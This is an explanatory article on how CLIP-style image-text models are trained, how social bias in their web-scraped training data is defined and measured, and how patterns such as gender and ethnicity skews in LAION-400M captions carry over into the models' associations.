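# Filtering Social Bias out of Image-Text Training Data and Its Effect on What CLIP-Style Models Learn

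## How CLIP-style models are trained and what counts as social bias

A CLIP-style model is a neural network that scores how well an image and a piece of text match. The type is named after CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. Google's SigLIP is a later example. Developers train these models on hundreds of millions or billions of web images, each paired with the text attached to it on its web page. That is far too many captions for people to read and correct, so the models learn whatever patterns the data contains. They learn what a tabby cat looks like, but also links between social groups and crime, particular occupations, or pleasant and unpleasant words.

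One way to reduce social bias in a CLIP-style model is to change the data before training. A developer can remove offensive material, captions that don't describe their images, or duplicates, or can drop examples until men and women appear in equal numbers. These methods change different properties of the data, so there is no reason to expect the same effect from all of them, though people often call them all "cleaning." Telling their effects apart requires some knowledge of how the models learn and a definition of bias precise enough to compute.

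### Learning from matched pairs

A CLIP-style model contains two encoders. The image encoder turns a picture into an embedding, which is a list of several hundred numbers, and the text encoder turns a caption into an embedding with the same number of entries. An embedding works like an arrow in a space with that many dimensions, and cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows point the same way. It is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at a right angle, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

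*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes how the original CLIP was trained. At each step, the training software draws a batch of $N$ image-text pairs, runs the images through one encoder and the captions through another, and computes the cosine similarity of every image with every caption. This gives an $N \times N$ grid. The $N$ entries on the diagonal are for pairs that occurred together on the web, and the other $N^2 - N$ are for images matched with captions from other pairs in the batch. Training adjusts both encoders to raise the diagonal similarities and lower the rest. OpenAI used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each step involved about a billion similarities.

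Radford and colleagues first tried to train a model to predict the exact words of each caption, but gave that up because it learned too slowly. Matching whole captions to images is easier because the model only has to distinguish the right caption from the thousands of wrong ones in the batch, not write a description. It can use any visible cue that helps it do this.

Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, give the standard contrastive loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. In slightly simpler notation it is

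$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(\log p_i+\log q_i\bigr),\qquad p_i=\frac{\exp(t\,c_{ii})}{\sum_{j}\exp(t\,c_{ij})},\qquad q_i=\frac{\exp(t\,c_{ii})}{\sum_{j}\exp(t\,c_{ji})}.$$

Here $N$ is again the number of pairs in the batch, and $c_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of image $i$ and caption $j$, so $c_{ii}$ is the similarity of a true pair. The sums over $j$ cover the whole batch. The temperature $t$ scales the similarities before they are compared, and the model learns it along with its other parameters. The fraction $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct caption for image $i$, out of all the captions in the batch. Likewise, $q_i$ is the probability that it gives to the correct image for caption $i$. If both probabilities were 1 for every pair, the loss would be zero.

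A batch of three image-caption pairs shows what the temperature does. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.3 with its own caption and 0.2 and 0.1 with the other two. With $t = 1$, the correct caption gets a probability of only 0.37, barely better than a random guess. OpenAI started training with $t$ at about 14 (the inverse of 0.07), and at that setting the same three similarities give the correct caption a probability of 0.77. Small differences in cosine similarity therefore matter a good deal, including the gaps of a few hundredths that appear in later measurements of bias.

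The loss treats every other caption in the batch as wrong, even one that describes the image well. Zhai and colleagues concede that this assumption is "noisy and imperfect". The loss also has no term for whether a cue is fair to use. If captions with the word "nurse" mostly accompany photographs of women, visible signs of gender help match images with those captions and lower the loss, just as a visible stethoscope would.

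SigLIP replaces this competition among captions with a separate prediction of whether each image-caption combination matches. The score for one combination then no longer depends on the rest of the batch, which saves memory and improves training on small batches.

### Where the encoders end up

In zero-shot classification, a user can use a trained model to sort images into categories it never had labels for. The user writes the candidate labels as text, such as "a photo of a nurse" and "a photo of a doctor", and picks the one with the highest cosine similarity to the image. Comparing one text query with many images in the same way allows image search.

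Search is still a major use of CLIP-style models in 2026. *PinCLIP* (Beal, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that Pinterest trained with SigLIP's loss on about 890 million images from its own site. Pinterest uses the model's embeddings in dozens of production systems, including search, the home feed and the panel of related images. *Granite Embedding Vision R2*, a 2026 model for searching document pages, has more than half of its weights in an encoder from SigLIP 2, Google's 2025 successor to SigLIP.

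*Pretraining of Medical Visual Encoders Toward Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many language models with image input start from a contrastively trained encoder. Google's Gemma 3, for example, has a SigLIP encoder with 400 million parameters, which Google left unchanged while training the language model, according to *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026). Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* that the encoder determines what visual information reaches the language model. However, *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) found that in Gemma 4 12B, the early and middle layers of the language model itself do the encoder's job.

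Developers use CLIP-style models both as components of image generators and to select training data for them. The survey *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026) describes some systems that interpret images with CLIP or SigLIP and generate them with a separate component. To build its training set, *WaiT for the Signal* (2026) used SigLIP 2 to score every candidate image against phrases such as "an image with a watermark". Beal and colleagues used OpenAI's CLIP to score image-text pairs for Pinterest's own model and discarded those below a threshold. An association in one encoder can therefore influence which examples the next model is trained on.

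### From web crawl to training set

OpenAI never released the data behind CLIP. Radford and colleagues say that it contains 400 million image-text pairs, which they found by searching for text that contained one of 500,000 queries. The list of queries began with every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia. They took at most 20,000 pairs per query to keep common subjects from far outnumbering rare ones. This cap evens out topics, but not the numbers of men and women, or of light-skinned and dark-skinned people, within a topic.

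Researchers outside OpenAI needed a substitute, and the LAION datasets are the most common one, according to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026). LAION is a volunteer-led research organisation. Its first large dataset, LAION-400M, appeared in 2021. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) reports that it has been used to train CLIP-style models and the image generators Stable Diffusion and Imagen. LAION-5B followed in 2022 with 5.85 billion pairs, 2.32 billion of them with English text.

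LAION-400M and LAION-5B both start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Their text comes from alt-text, the description that a page's author can attach to an image for when the image doesn't load or when a blind reader's software reads the page aloud. Alt-text ranges from careful descriptions to product codes and strings of keywords meant for search engines. For LAION-400M, Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (*LAION-400M*, 2021) dropped alt-texts under five characters and image files under five kilobytes, and removed duplicates by web address and alt-text. They then used OpenAI's CLIP, an older model whose own training data nobody outside OpenAI can inspect, to compute the cosine similarity of each image and its text. They discarded every pair below 0.3, a cutoff they chose by looking at examples. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) reports cutoffs of 0.28 for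 English and 0.26 for everything else, and says that filtering by CLIP similarity removed about 90 percent of some 50 billion candidates.

LAION also left most offensive material in. Its team removed what its tools flagged as illegal, but only tagged LAION-5B entries for pornography, violence and similar content, letting users decide whether to exclude them. The team advised against using the dataset in deployed products without carefully studying the resulting biases. LAION distributes web addresses rather than images, so the dataset shrinks as pages disappear. By September 2022, Girrbach and colleagues could still download 90.7 percent of LAION-400M.

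Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023), in *DataComp*, built a pool of image-text pairs for experiments on filtering, and most of the data they found dropped out before any quality filtering. They extracted about 88 billion distinct combinations of image address and alt-text from Common Crawl, tried to download some 40 billion, and obtained 16.8 billion. They used classifiers to remove pairs with obscene, sexual or threatening text or explicit images, which left 13.6 billion. Removing near-copies of images in standard test sets left 13.1 billion, from which they randomly drew the 12.8 billion pairs in CommonPool. They also blurred the faces they detected. Researchers who enter the DataComp benchmark choose a subset of this pool and train a CLIP model on it with fixed code and a fixed amount of computing, so any difference between two entries comes from the data. The best-known subset, DataComp-1B,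 has 1.4 billion pairs.

Google's counterpart is WebLI, which is private. For *PaLI*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2022) collected 10 billion images with 12 billion alt-texts in 109 languages, and kept only the tenth with the highest quality scores for their own model. Google trained SigLIP on WebLI's English part. For *SigLIP 2*, Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) drew 90 percent of the pairs from English pages and applied a filter from *CLIP the Bias* (Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) meant to reduce social bias. SigLIP 2 is thus one of the few widely available encoders whose developers deliberately balanced the training data.

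The way image-text datasets are built has changed little since LAION. *DanQing* (2026), a Chinese-language dataset, also begins with Common Crawl. Early rules on the source and text left 706 million pairs, of which 475 million downloaded successfully. Further filters for text quality, safety and the match between image and caption left just under 100 million. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), a case study of DataComp, calls the data before the CLIP filter the "raw dataset" and the data after it the "filtered dataset". The distinction is useful, though a "raw" dataset has usually been through several rounds of removal already.

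### Two kinds of bias

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues distinguish representation bias, which concerns how often a group appears, from association bias, which concerns what the group appears with. Each is defined for both the data and the trained model.

Take a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and a list of $m$ groups. For each example, let $s_k$ equal 1 if group $k$ appears in it and 0 if not, and let $\pi_k$ be the share of examples in which the group ought to appear. The representation bias of the data is

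$$\max_{k}\,\bigl|\pi_k-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}[s_k]\bigr|,$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}$ means the average over the dataset. If the target is half men and half women, and men appear in 80 percent of the images and women in 20 percent, the representation bias is 0.3. The formula doesn't supply the target. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues leave it open deliberately, because the right mix depends on what the data is for.

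For association bias, add a list of concepts, such as occupations, and let $y_r$ equal 1 if concept $r$ appears in the example. The association bias of the data is

$$\max_{k,r}\,\bigl|\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}[y_r\mid s_k=1]-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}[y_r\mid s_k=0]\bigr|.$$

This measure is the largest gap between how often a concept occurs when the group is present and how often it occurs when the group is absent. If 6 percent of the images of men show a pilot and 1 percent of the other images do, the gap for pilots is 0.05.

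Either bias can occur without the other. In a dataset of 800 photographs of men and 200 of women, 80 of the men and 20 of the women might be pilots. Four in five pilots are then men, which many people would call a stereotype, but a tenth of each group are pilots, so the association bias is zero and the whole skew is one of representation. If a dataset instead has 500 men and 500 women, and its 100 pilots are all men, the representation bias is zero but the association bias is 0.2, which a developer who only counts men and women would miss.

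For a trained model, the model's own output takes the place of the labels. Let $f_k(\mathbf{x})$ be the probability that the model assigns to group $k$ for an example $\mathbf{x}$. The model's representation bias is

$$\max_{k}\,\bigl|\pi_k-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}[f_k(\mathbf{x})]\bigr|.$$

This is most telling for images that give no evidence either way. Offer a model the labels "man" and "woman" for pictures of bridges and teapots, and it ought to have no preference. If it gives "man" a probability of 0.6 on average, its representation bias against an even target is 0.1. The model's association bias has the same form as the one for data, with $f_r(\mathbf{x})$ now the probability that the model assigns to concept $r$:

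$$\max_{k,r}\,\bigl|\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}[f_r(\mathbf{x})\mid s_k=1]-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}[f_r(\mathbf{x})\mid s_k=0]\bigr|.$$

If a model gives the label "nurse" an average probability of 0.3 for photographs of women and 0.1 for photographs of men, the gap is 0.2. Published tests of trained models often use other scores, but most compare groups in roughly this way.

These definitions cover only the groups and concepts that someone has chosen to list, and they depend on perceived gender or ethnicity, which a classifier usually guesses from the image or caption. They also measure the difference between rates rather than the ratio, so a concept that occurs in 0.1 percent of images of one group and 0.01 percent of the others adds a gap of less than a thousandth, although it is ten times as common in the first group. Many slurs and crime words are probably this rare. A dataset that mirrored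 a country's workforce exactly would still show association bias wherever men and women do different jobs. Whether that is a fault is a judgement about what the model is for, and Alabdulmohsin and colleagues themselves say that fairness cannot be reduced to statistics.

### Four ways to change the data

With these terms in place, the four interventions look quite different from one another.

| Intervention | Information it uses | What it removes |
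|---|---|---|
| Content filter | The image or the caption, checked by a word list or classifier for sexual, hateful, threatening or stereotyped material | Pairs with a match or a score above a cutoff |
| Quality filter | Similarity of image and caption according to an existing model; caption length, language, image size | Pairs with low similarity, very short captions, unwanted languages or tiny images |
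| Deduplication | Resemblance between examples: the same web address and alt-text, a nearly identical image, or a very close embedding | Surplus copies, and copies of test images |
| Data balancing | Group and concept labels across the whole dataset | Examples from over-represented combinations, until the chosen statistics are equal |

Only data balancing uses group membership as an input and directly targets the quantities in the formulas above. It can also reweight examples without removing any. The other three may still shift those quantities substantially as a side effect. A content filter that catches hateful captions about one group also reduces how often that group appears. A quality filter can do the same if the scoring model handles some groups' captions worse than others'.

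Real datasets nearly always combine several of these steps. The most explicit pairs had been removed from CommonPool before any researcher tried a quality filter on it, and SigLIP 2 added balancing to WebLI's existing filters. Comparing two finished models therefore seldom isolates the effect of one intervention. Isolating it requires training at least two models on the same pool, with a single filter as the only difference.

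## How hidden associations in a model are measured

To compare two models trained on differently filtered data, a researcher needs a bias score for each. The usual scores for CLIP-style models are all based on cosine similarities. Some compare the similarities directly, so they can detect hidden associations, which are present in the embeddings but don't change any visible result. Others measure the results the similarities produce, such as the label an image gets or the photographs at the top of a search. A model can do well on one score and badly on another.

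### The embedding association test

The embedding association test adapts the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists measure how quickly people pair words or faces with categories. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan published a version for word embeddings in 2017, and later researchers extended it to sentences and images.

The test takes four sets of inputs. Sets $X$ and $Y$ stand for two groups, such as photographs of men and photographs of women. Sets $A$ and $B$ stand for two contrasting concepts, such as career and family. Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Supplementary Materials for Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP*, set out the calculation. For each item $w$ in either group, the first step is

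$$s(w,A,B)=\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b),$$

which is how much closer $w$ lies to the first concept than to the second. The second step compares the groups and divides by the standard deviation of $s$ over all their members:

$$d=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in X}s(x,A,B)-\operatorname{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y,A,B)}{\operatorname{std}_{w\in X\cup Y}\,s(w,A,B)}.$$

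The result $d$ is the effect size. With the sets in the order above, a positive $d$ means that images of men lean further towards career than images of women do. Both groups might still be closer to family, since $d$ is also positive when $s$ averages −0.01 for men and −0.05 for women.

Dividing by the standard deviation keeps $d$ between −2 and 2 when the two groups are the same size. In that case, the variance of all the scores equals the variance within the groups plus the square of half the gap between their means, so the gap can't exceed two standard deviations.

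A permutation test then checks whether the gap could be due to chance. It pools the two groups and splits them into equal halves in every possible way. The p-value is the share of splits that give a gap at least as large as the real one. Zhang and colleagues call a result significant below 0.1, which is more lenient than the usual 0.05. Their sets are small, with 6 to 55 images or 5 to 32 sentences each.

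The sign of $d$ depends on the order of the sets, which varies between papers. In *Multimodal Bias* (Mandal, Little and Leavy, 2023), a positive score means a lean towards men. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025), which covers 131 models, uses positive scores for agreement with a documented human stereotype. In its gender test, a positive score means that pleasant words lie closer to women.

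*A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) systematically overestimates bias.

### Testing one word at a time

The four-set test needs concepts that are opposites. Psychologists have validated such pairs with people, but *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) points out that nobody has confirmed that they are opposites in CLIP's embedding space. The one-concept version avoids the problem by dropping the second concept. It compares a single word with images of the two groups. Girrbach and colleagues use it in this form:

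$$d=\frac{\mu_F-\mu_M}{\sigma}.$$

Here $\mu_F$ is the word's average cosine similarity to a set of images of women, $\mu_M$ is its average similarity to a set of images of men, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the similarities across both sets. A positive value means the word is closer on average to the images of women.

Suppose a word has similarities of 0.24, 0.26 and 0.28 with three images of women, and 0.20, 0.22 and 0.24 with three images of men. The means are 0.26 and 0.22, a gap of 0.04. The mean of all six values is 0.24, and their squared distances from it add up to 0.004. Dividing by six and taking the square root gives a population standard deviation of about 0.0258. The effect size is the gap divided by this standard deviation, 0.04 / 0.0258, or about 1.55. With so few images, the choice of formula matters, since the sample standard deviation, which divides by five instead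 of six, gives an effect size of about 1.41.

An effect size of 1.55 is large when the maximum is 2, but six images are very weak evidence. There are 20 ways to split them into two groups of three, and four of those give a gap of at least 0.04 in either direction. The p-value is therefore 0.2, which isn't significant even by the lenient standard.

The effect size also doesn't show how big the gap is. If all six similarities were ten times closer to 0.24, the women's values would be 0.240, 0.242 and 0.244 and the men's 0.236, 0.238 and 0.240. The gap would shrink to 0.004, but the standard deviation would shrink in proportion, so $d$ would still be 1.55. If a paper reports only $d$, readers can't tell whether the association is strong enough to change what the model does.

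*Bias Begets Bias* (2024) tested photographs of medical professionals with CLIPScore, a CLIP-based measure of how well an image fits a text. Photographs of men scored on average 0.02 higher than those of women for "doctor" and 0.061 lower for "nurse". Developers use CLIPScore to grade image generators, and a generator that drew only male doctors and female nurses would score over 5 percent higher than one that drew both sexes equally.

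### Labels for people, and labels for objects

In zero-shot classification, parity is the difference in how readily a model gives a label to two groups. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues offered their models two labels for each photograph of a person: the name of an occupation and an empty string. They averaged the probability of the occupation separately over the men and the women, and then averaged the absolute difference over all $R$ occupations:

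$$\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\bigl|p(r\mid\text{man})-p(r\mid\text{woman})\bigr|.$$

A score of zero means that the model assigns every occupation equally readily to both groups. The score averages the gaps across occupations, whereas the definition of association bias in the previous section takes the largest gap, so a large gap for one occupation can have little effect on the score. If the model has a gap of 0.5 for one occupation out of fifty and none for the rest, the score is only 0.01.

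Mandal and colleagues counted how often CLIP ranked each label first for a photograph. They searched the web for "man" and "woman" in languages of nine regions, collected 1,260 photographs, and had OpenAI's CLIP label them from lists of occupations and personality adjectives. Among the photographs found in Arabic, the most common adjective for men was "knowledgeable", with 22 images, and the most common for women were "modest", with 19, and "feminine", with 18. The second most common for men was "cowardly", so the associations with men weren't all flattering. This method is easy to understand, but it misses any label that always ranks a close second.

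Labels can also be used to test whether a model defaults to one gender. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues took 8,000 random images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, and used the models to classify each image with the labels "man" and "woman". They reported the average of $p(\text{man})-p(\text{woman})$. The size of this score is always twice the model's representation bias against an even target.

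The two probabilities must add up to 1, so there is no "neither" option, and a slight but constant difference between the labels' similarities looks like a preference. Opposite associations can also cancel out in the average, so a model that links cars to men and handbags to women equally strongly could score zero.

Researchers have recently begun to measure defaults inside models that answer questions about images. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) uses a score called LALS, which compares a model's internal representations of parts of an image with their nearest neighbours in a reference set labelled by gender. The paper first tested the score on scenes with visible people, such as one kitchen shown empty, with a man, with a woman, and with both. The score was near zero for the empty kitchen, and shuffling the gender labels made the signal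 collapse. These checks make it harder to dismiss a lean towards one gender in an ambiguous image as a flaw in the score.

### Skew in search results

For image search, the usual measure is MaxSkew@k. The researcher enters a neutral query such as "a photo of a doctor", takes the $k$ most similar images from a labelled pool, and computes

$$\text{MaxSkew@}k=\max_{g}\,\ln\frac{\phi_g(k)}{1/m},$$

where $\phi_g(k)$ is group $g$'s share of those images and $m$ is the number of groups. If 700 of the top 1,000 images show men, the skew is $\ln(0.7/0.5)$, or about 0.34. An even result scores 0. The highest possible score is $\ln m$, which is 0.69 for two groups and 1.95 for seven, so a score for race isn't directly comparable with one for gender. The measure also doesn't record which group came out ahead.

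Zhang and colleagues pair it with a second measure, NDKL, that takes account of the order of the results:

$$\text{NDKL@}k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{1}{\log_2(i+1)}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_i\,\|\,P).$$

Here $P_i$ is the mix of groups among the first $i$ results, $P$ is the even mix, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two mixes are the same. The logarithm gives the first results more weight, and $Z$ is a normalising constant. If the first twenty results are all men and the full 1,000 are evenly mixed, MaxSkew@1000 is zero but NDKL is not.

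Both measures depend on the pool. With 600 men and 600 women to choose from, the top 1,000 can include at most 600 men, so MaxSkew@1000 can't exceed 0.18 however biased the model is.

The six-image example shows how the measures can give different results. The parity row uses CLIP's starting temperature of about 14, and the model chooses between the word and an alternative label that has a similarity of 0.24 with every image.

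| Measure | Original similarities | Same pattern, ten times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in mean similarity | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| Effect size $d$ | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| Zero-shot parity | 0.14 | 0.014 |
| MaxSkew@2 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Shrinking the gap nearly removes the difference in labelling but doesn't change the search results, because search depends only on the order of the images, and the two closest to the word are still both of women. A filter that weakened an association tenfold could therefore look like a success when measured by labelling and a complete failure when measured by search.

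### Faces, scenes and guessed identities

The choice of test photographs can affect the measured skew as much as the choice of model. In Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli's *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP* (2024), four unmodified CLIP models had gender skews of 0.14 to 0.22 on FairFace and 0.07 to 0.13 on UTKFace, two sets of face photographs. On FACET, which shows people's whole bodies, all four had skews of 0.48 or 0.49, roughly the value when four in five search results show the same gender. The model with the highest skew on FairFace had the lowest on FACET. Clothing and tools probably account for some of the increase, since face crops leave them out. Some of it may also come from unequal numbers of men and women in the photographs being searched, because the formula compares all results with an even split.

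Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, removed that second explanation by using equal numbers of men and women, and still found that the surroundings mattered. They first showed that a simple classifier, given only a list of the objects in a photograph, guessed the person's gender correctly 71 to 81 percent of the time on four benchmarks, where chance would be 50 percent.

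They then altered the photographs without changing how people perceived anyone's gender, and remeasured the skew of five CLIP-style models. Blacking out a tenth of the objects changed the skew of one small CLIP model by 17 percent on average, and blurring backgrounds changed it by up to 51 percent on one benchmark. For a small SigLIP model, masking objects changed the skew by at most 12 percent, and blurring by up to 28 percent. After a light blur, nine of SigLIP's top ten images for "a photo of an unkind person" dropped out of the top ten. The blur also changed which models ranked as least biased. Changes in brightness, which has little to do with gender in most of these benchmarks, usually made little difference.

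Hirota and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks measure reactions to objects and backgrounds more than gender bias. This objection is fair if the aim is to test whether the encoder links gender itself to a concept. It matters less for image search, where users see a page full of men whether the model responded to the men's faces or to the offices behind them. Hirota and colleagues recommend reporting each score with how much it moves when objects or backgrounds are changed. Their measure ignores direction, though, so a 20 percent change could mean more skew or less.

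Controlled images help separate the two causes. CausalFace, the image set used in *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model*, consists of artificial faces, but its creators acknowledge that models may respond to them differently than to real photographs. Girrbach and colleagues found that one CLIP model's measured bias matched its training data more closely when they tested the model on images from that data than on CausalFace.

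Group labels also introduce error, because they usually record how a person looks to someone else. Girrbach and colleagues had two people label the gender and ethnicity of 648 images. The two agreed only moderately on ethnicity, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.65 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Kappa between people and the automatic classifier was 0.64, so much of the disagreement comes from the categories rather than the software. The classifier never confused men with women in this check, but it sometimes assigned a gender from clothing when the person was mostly hidden. A test for links between clothing and gender then partly measures how the classifier made its labels.

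Most of these tests also include only two genders. Mandal and colleagues describe their focus on men and women as preliminary, and Girrbach and colleagues call binary labels a key limitation. A low score on such a test provides no evidence of how a model treats non-binary people.

### The choice of words

Near-synonyms can give different results. The GDELT Project's *Gender Race Bias in Multimodal Image Embedding Models* describes an informal trial in which CLIP ranked six photographs, one of a man and one of a woman from each of three ethnic groups. The ranking followed both race and gender exactly for "competent", but only race for "highly skilled". Lighting or pose could explain some of this, since each combination of race and gender had only one photograph. Still, a study that tested only one of these phrases would have reached a conclusion about gender that depended on which phrase it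 used.

Ghate and colleagues measured the effect of wording on a much larger scale. They replaced the pleasant and unpleasant words and images of earlier association tests with ones that people had rated for pleasantness. The variance of the effect sizes fell by about 5 percent overall but by 34 percent in the tests that used only text, so a good part of the apparent variation in those tests came from the old word lists.

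### Different biases in images and text

The two encoders of a CLIP-style model can have different associations. Zhang and colleagues ran six association tests on both encoders of one CLIP model, comparing images only with images and sentences only with sentences. The image encoder had a significant positive effect size for gender and career, with men closer to career and women closer to family. The text encoder's typical biases were about race and about gender and science.

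For gender and science, the two encoders differed even in direction. A positive score in this test matches the usual stereotype, with men closer to science and women closer to liberal arts. The text encoder's effect size was large, negative and significant, so its association ran against the stereotype. The image encoder's effect size was small, positive and not significant.

Some of the difference in this comparison may come from the examples rather than the encoders, because a photograph of a laboratory and a sentence about science are different inputs. But Ghate and colleagues, who compared images with text directly, also found that bias depends heavily on which kinds of input a test combines. A score from the text encoder alone is therefore a poor guide to bias in image search or zero-shot classification, which both compare text with images.

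### Slur-like links and default genders

The most direct way to find a strong link between one group and a slur or an accusation is the one-concept test with that word. The four-set test can hide the link because it averages the word with others. If a slur is one of 25 unpleasant words and its similarity to one group is 0.1 higher than to the other, while the other 24 words show no difference, the gap in average similarity is only 0.004. Zero-shot classification can reveal the link if the harmful word is among the labels, and search can if someone enters the word as a query. A benchmark made up of occupations will miss the link because it doesn't include the word.

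The Montreal AI Ethics Institute has summarized a large test of how often models give people harmful labels. The test used more than 70,000 videos from the Casual Conversations datasets, in which participants reported their own age and gender, so no one had to guess them. Several leading models were four to seven times more likely to give a harmful label to people with darker skin. For one large CLIP model, the most common harmful label tended to be "primates". Larger encoders gave harmful labels with more confidence, and progress on standard vision tasks didn't remove the disparity.

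One way to detect whether a model defaults to one gender is to test it on images without people, as the ImageNet test does. Searching a balanced pool for "a photo of a person" could also reveal such a default, as could the one-concept test with the word "person". Occupation tests may miss it entirely because they only compare photographs of men with photographs of women.

A model can also keep its stereotypes after losing its default. Suppose that images of objects have an average similarity of 0.21 with "man" and 0.19 with "woman". At the starting temperature, this gives "man" a probability of about 0.57. If training on different data brings both similarities to 0.20, the model no longer has that default, but the word "nurse" may be no closer to photographs of men than before.

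Real models show this kind of split. When Alabdulmohsin and colleagues compared two ways of balancing the same data, the method that reduced the default more had a smaller effect on the link between gender and occupation. Effects can also differ between gender and race. In *Data Matters Most*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) found that replacing OpenAI's training data with LAION's reduced gender skew but increased racial skew.

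A low score isn't always an improvement. An encoder that couldn't detect gender at all would show no gender association on any of these tests, but it also couldn't tell a caption about a father from one about a mother. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues therefore also tested whether their models could still recognise gender after balancing.

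## How patterns in the data become associations in the model

A filter can weaken an association only to the extent that it removes the examples the model would learn it from. Measuring this requires knowing who appears in the training images and which words accompany them, but captions rarely mention a person's gender or ethnicity. Girrbach and colleagues therefore labelled the people in LAION-400M from the images themselves, then compared the dataset with models trained on it.

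### Labelling 200 million people

The team used automatic tools at every step because 376 million images were too many to inspect by hand. The object detector YOLO11 drew a box around each person it detected, producing 277 million boxes. The researchers set its confidence threshold low because they preferred a few false boxes to missed people. When a human annotator checked 200 images, 82.5 percent were correct, 10 percent had a box around something that wasn't a person, and 7.5 percent lacked a box for someone. The team then dropped every box with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels didn't reliably match human labels below that size. This left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images.

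Many boxes contained several people, or someone mostly hidden, so the team trained its own gender classifier. Three vision-language models labelled three million boxes as female, male, mixed or unclear. The team kept 25,000 boxes per label on which all three models agreed, though for the rare "mixed" label it also accepted some on which only two agreed. The team then fine-tuned a SigLIP model on most of these 100,000 boxes and used it to label the whole dataset. The classifier matched 97 percent of the labels held back for testing, but those labels came from the same three models, so this figure mainly measures how well it imitated them. Its accuracy was 95 percent on Phase and 90 percent on FACET, two collections that other researchers had labelled.

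The team used seven ethnicity categories: Black, East Asian, Latino, Middle Eastern, South Asian, Southeast Asian and White. To find enough examples of each, it searched the captions for related countries and terms, and kept an image only when all three models chose the category the caption suggested. The classifier trained on these images reached 87 percent on held-out examples. Its training examples were people whose looks fitted a category clearly enough for three models to agree, but many people in the full dataset are harder to place, even for human annotators.

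### Who appears, and with which words

Men make up about 42 percent of the boxes and women 35 percent, with the rest mixed or unclear. Girrbach and colleagues think this imbalance explains why CLIP models treat men as the default. Only 17 percent of the images show both men and women. A caption usually describes a whole image, so when everyone in the image is the same gender, the model can link that gender to every word in the caption.

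The classifier labelled about 28 percent of the people as White, roughly four times the share of the next largest group, Black people. It found no clear sign of ethnicity in more than half of the boxes.

The team then searched the captions for 63 crime-related words, such as "burglar", "terrorist" and "arrest". It left out images with mixed or unclear groups and compared each group's share of the remaining images with its overall share of the dataset.

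| Group | Change in share when the caption has a crime word |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

These are relative changes. Middle Eastern people's share is about three times as large as usual, but they appear in so few images that they remain a minority even among the crime captions.

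A word search can't distinguish a suspect from a victim, a police officer or an actor. Some of the words, such as "battery", also have harmless meanings. The figures are therefore a poor guide to what the captions claim about people. They are a better guide to what a CLIP-style model might learn from the captions, because training rewards the model for matching the word with the image, whatever role the person has in the story.

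The imbalance extends beyond crime words. Girrbach and colleagues scored the tone of the captions. Excluding neutral captions, 33 percent were negative for images of men, 21 percent for images of women, and 40 percent for images of Middle Eastern people, the highest of any ethnic group. A filter based on a list of crime words would miss many of these negative captions.

### From co-occurrence to bias scores

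Girrbach and colleagues tested whether such imbalances carry over into models by computing two numbers for each of 2,261 social categories, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For the first, which describes the data, they took the captions that contain the word and whose images show only women or only men, and calculated the share whose images show women. The second, which describes the model, is the one-concept effect size for the same word. They left out words with fewer than 100 occurrences in the dataset because the share would be unreliable.

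Each word then gives one point on a graph, with the data on one axis and the model on the other. The researchers drew the best straight line through the points and reported how well it fits:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_c (d_c-\hat d_c)^2}{\sum_c (d_c-\bar d)^2}.$$

Here $d_c$ is the model's effect size for word $c$, $\hat d_c$ is the value the line predicts for that word, and $\bar d$ is the average effect size over all words. $R^2$ is 1 if every point lies on the line and 0 if the line predicts no better than the average does.

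For one small CLIP model, the researchers found an $R^2$ of 0.71 when they measured the effect size with photographs from LAION-400M itself, and 0.64 and 0.57 with two other image sets. They found similar patterns in 12 CLIP models.

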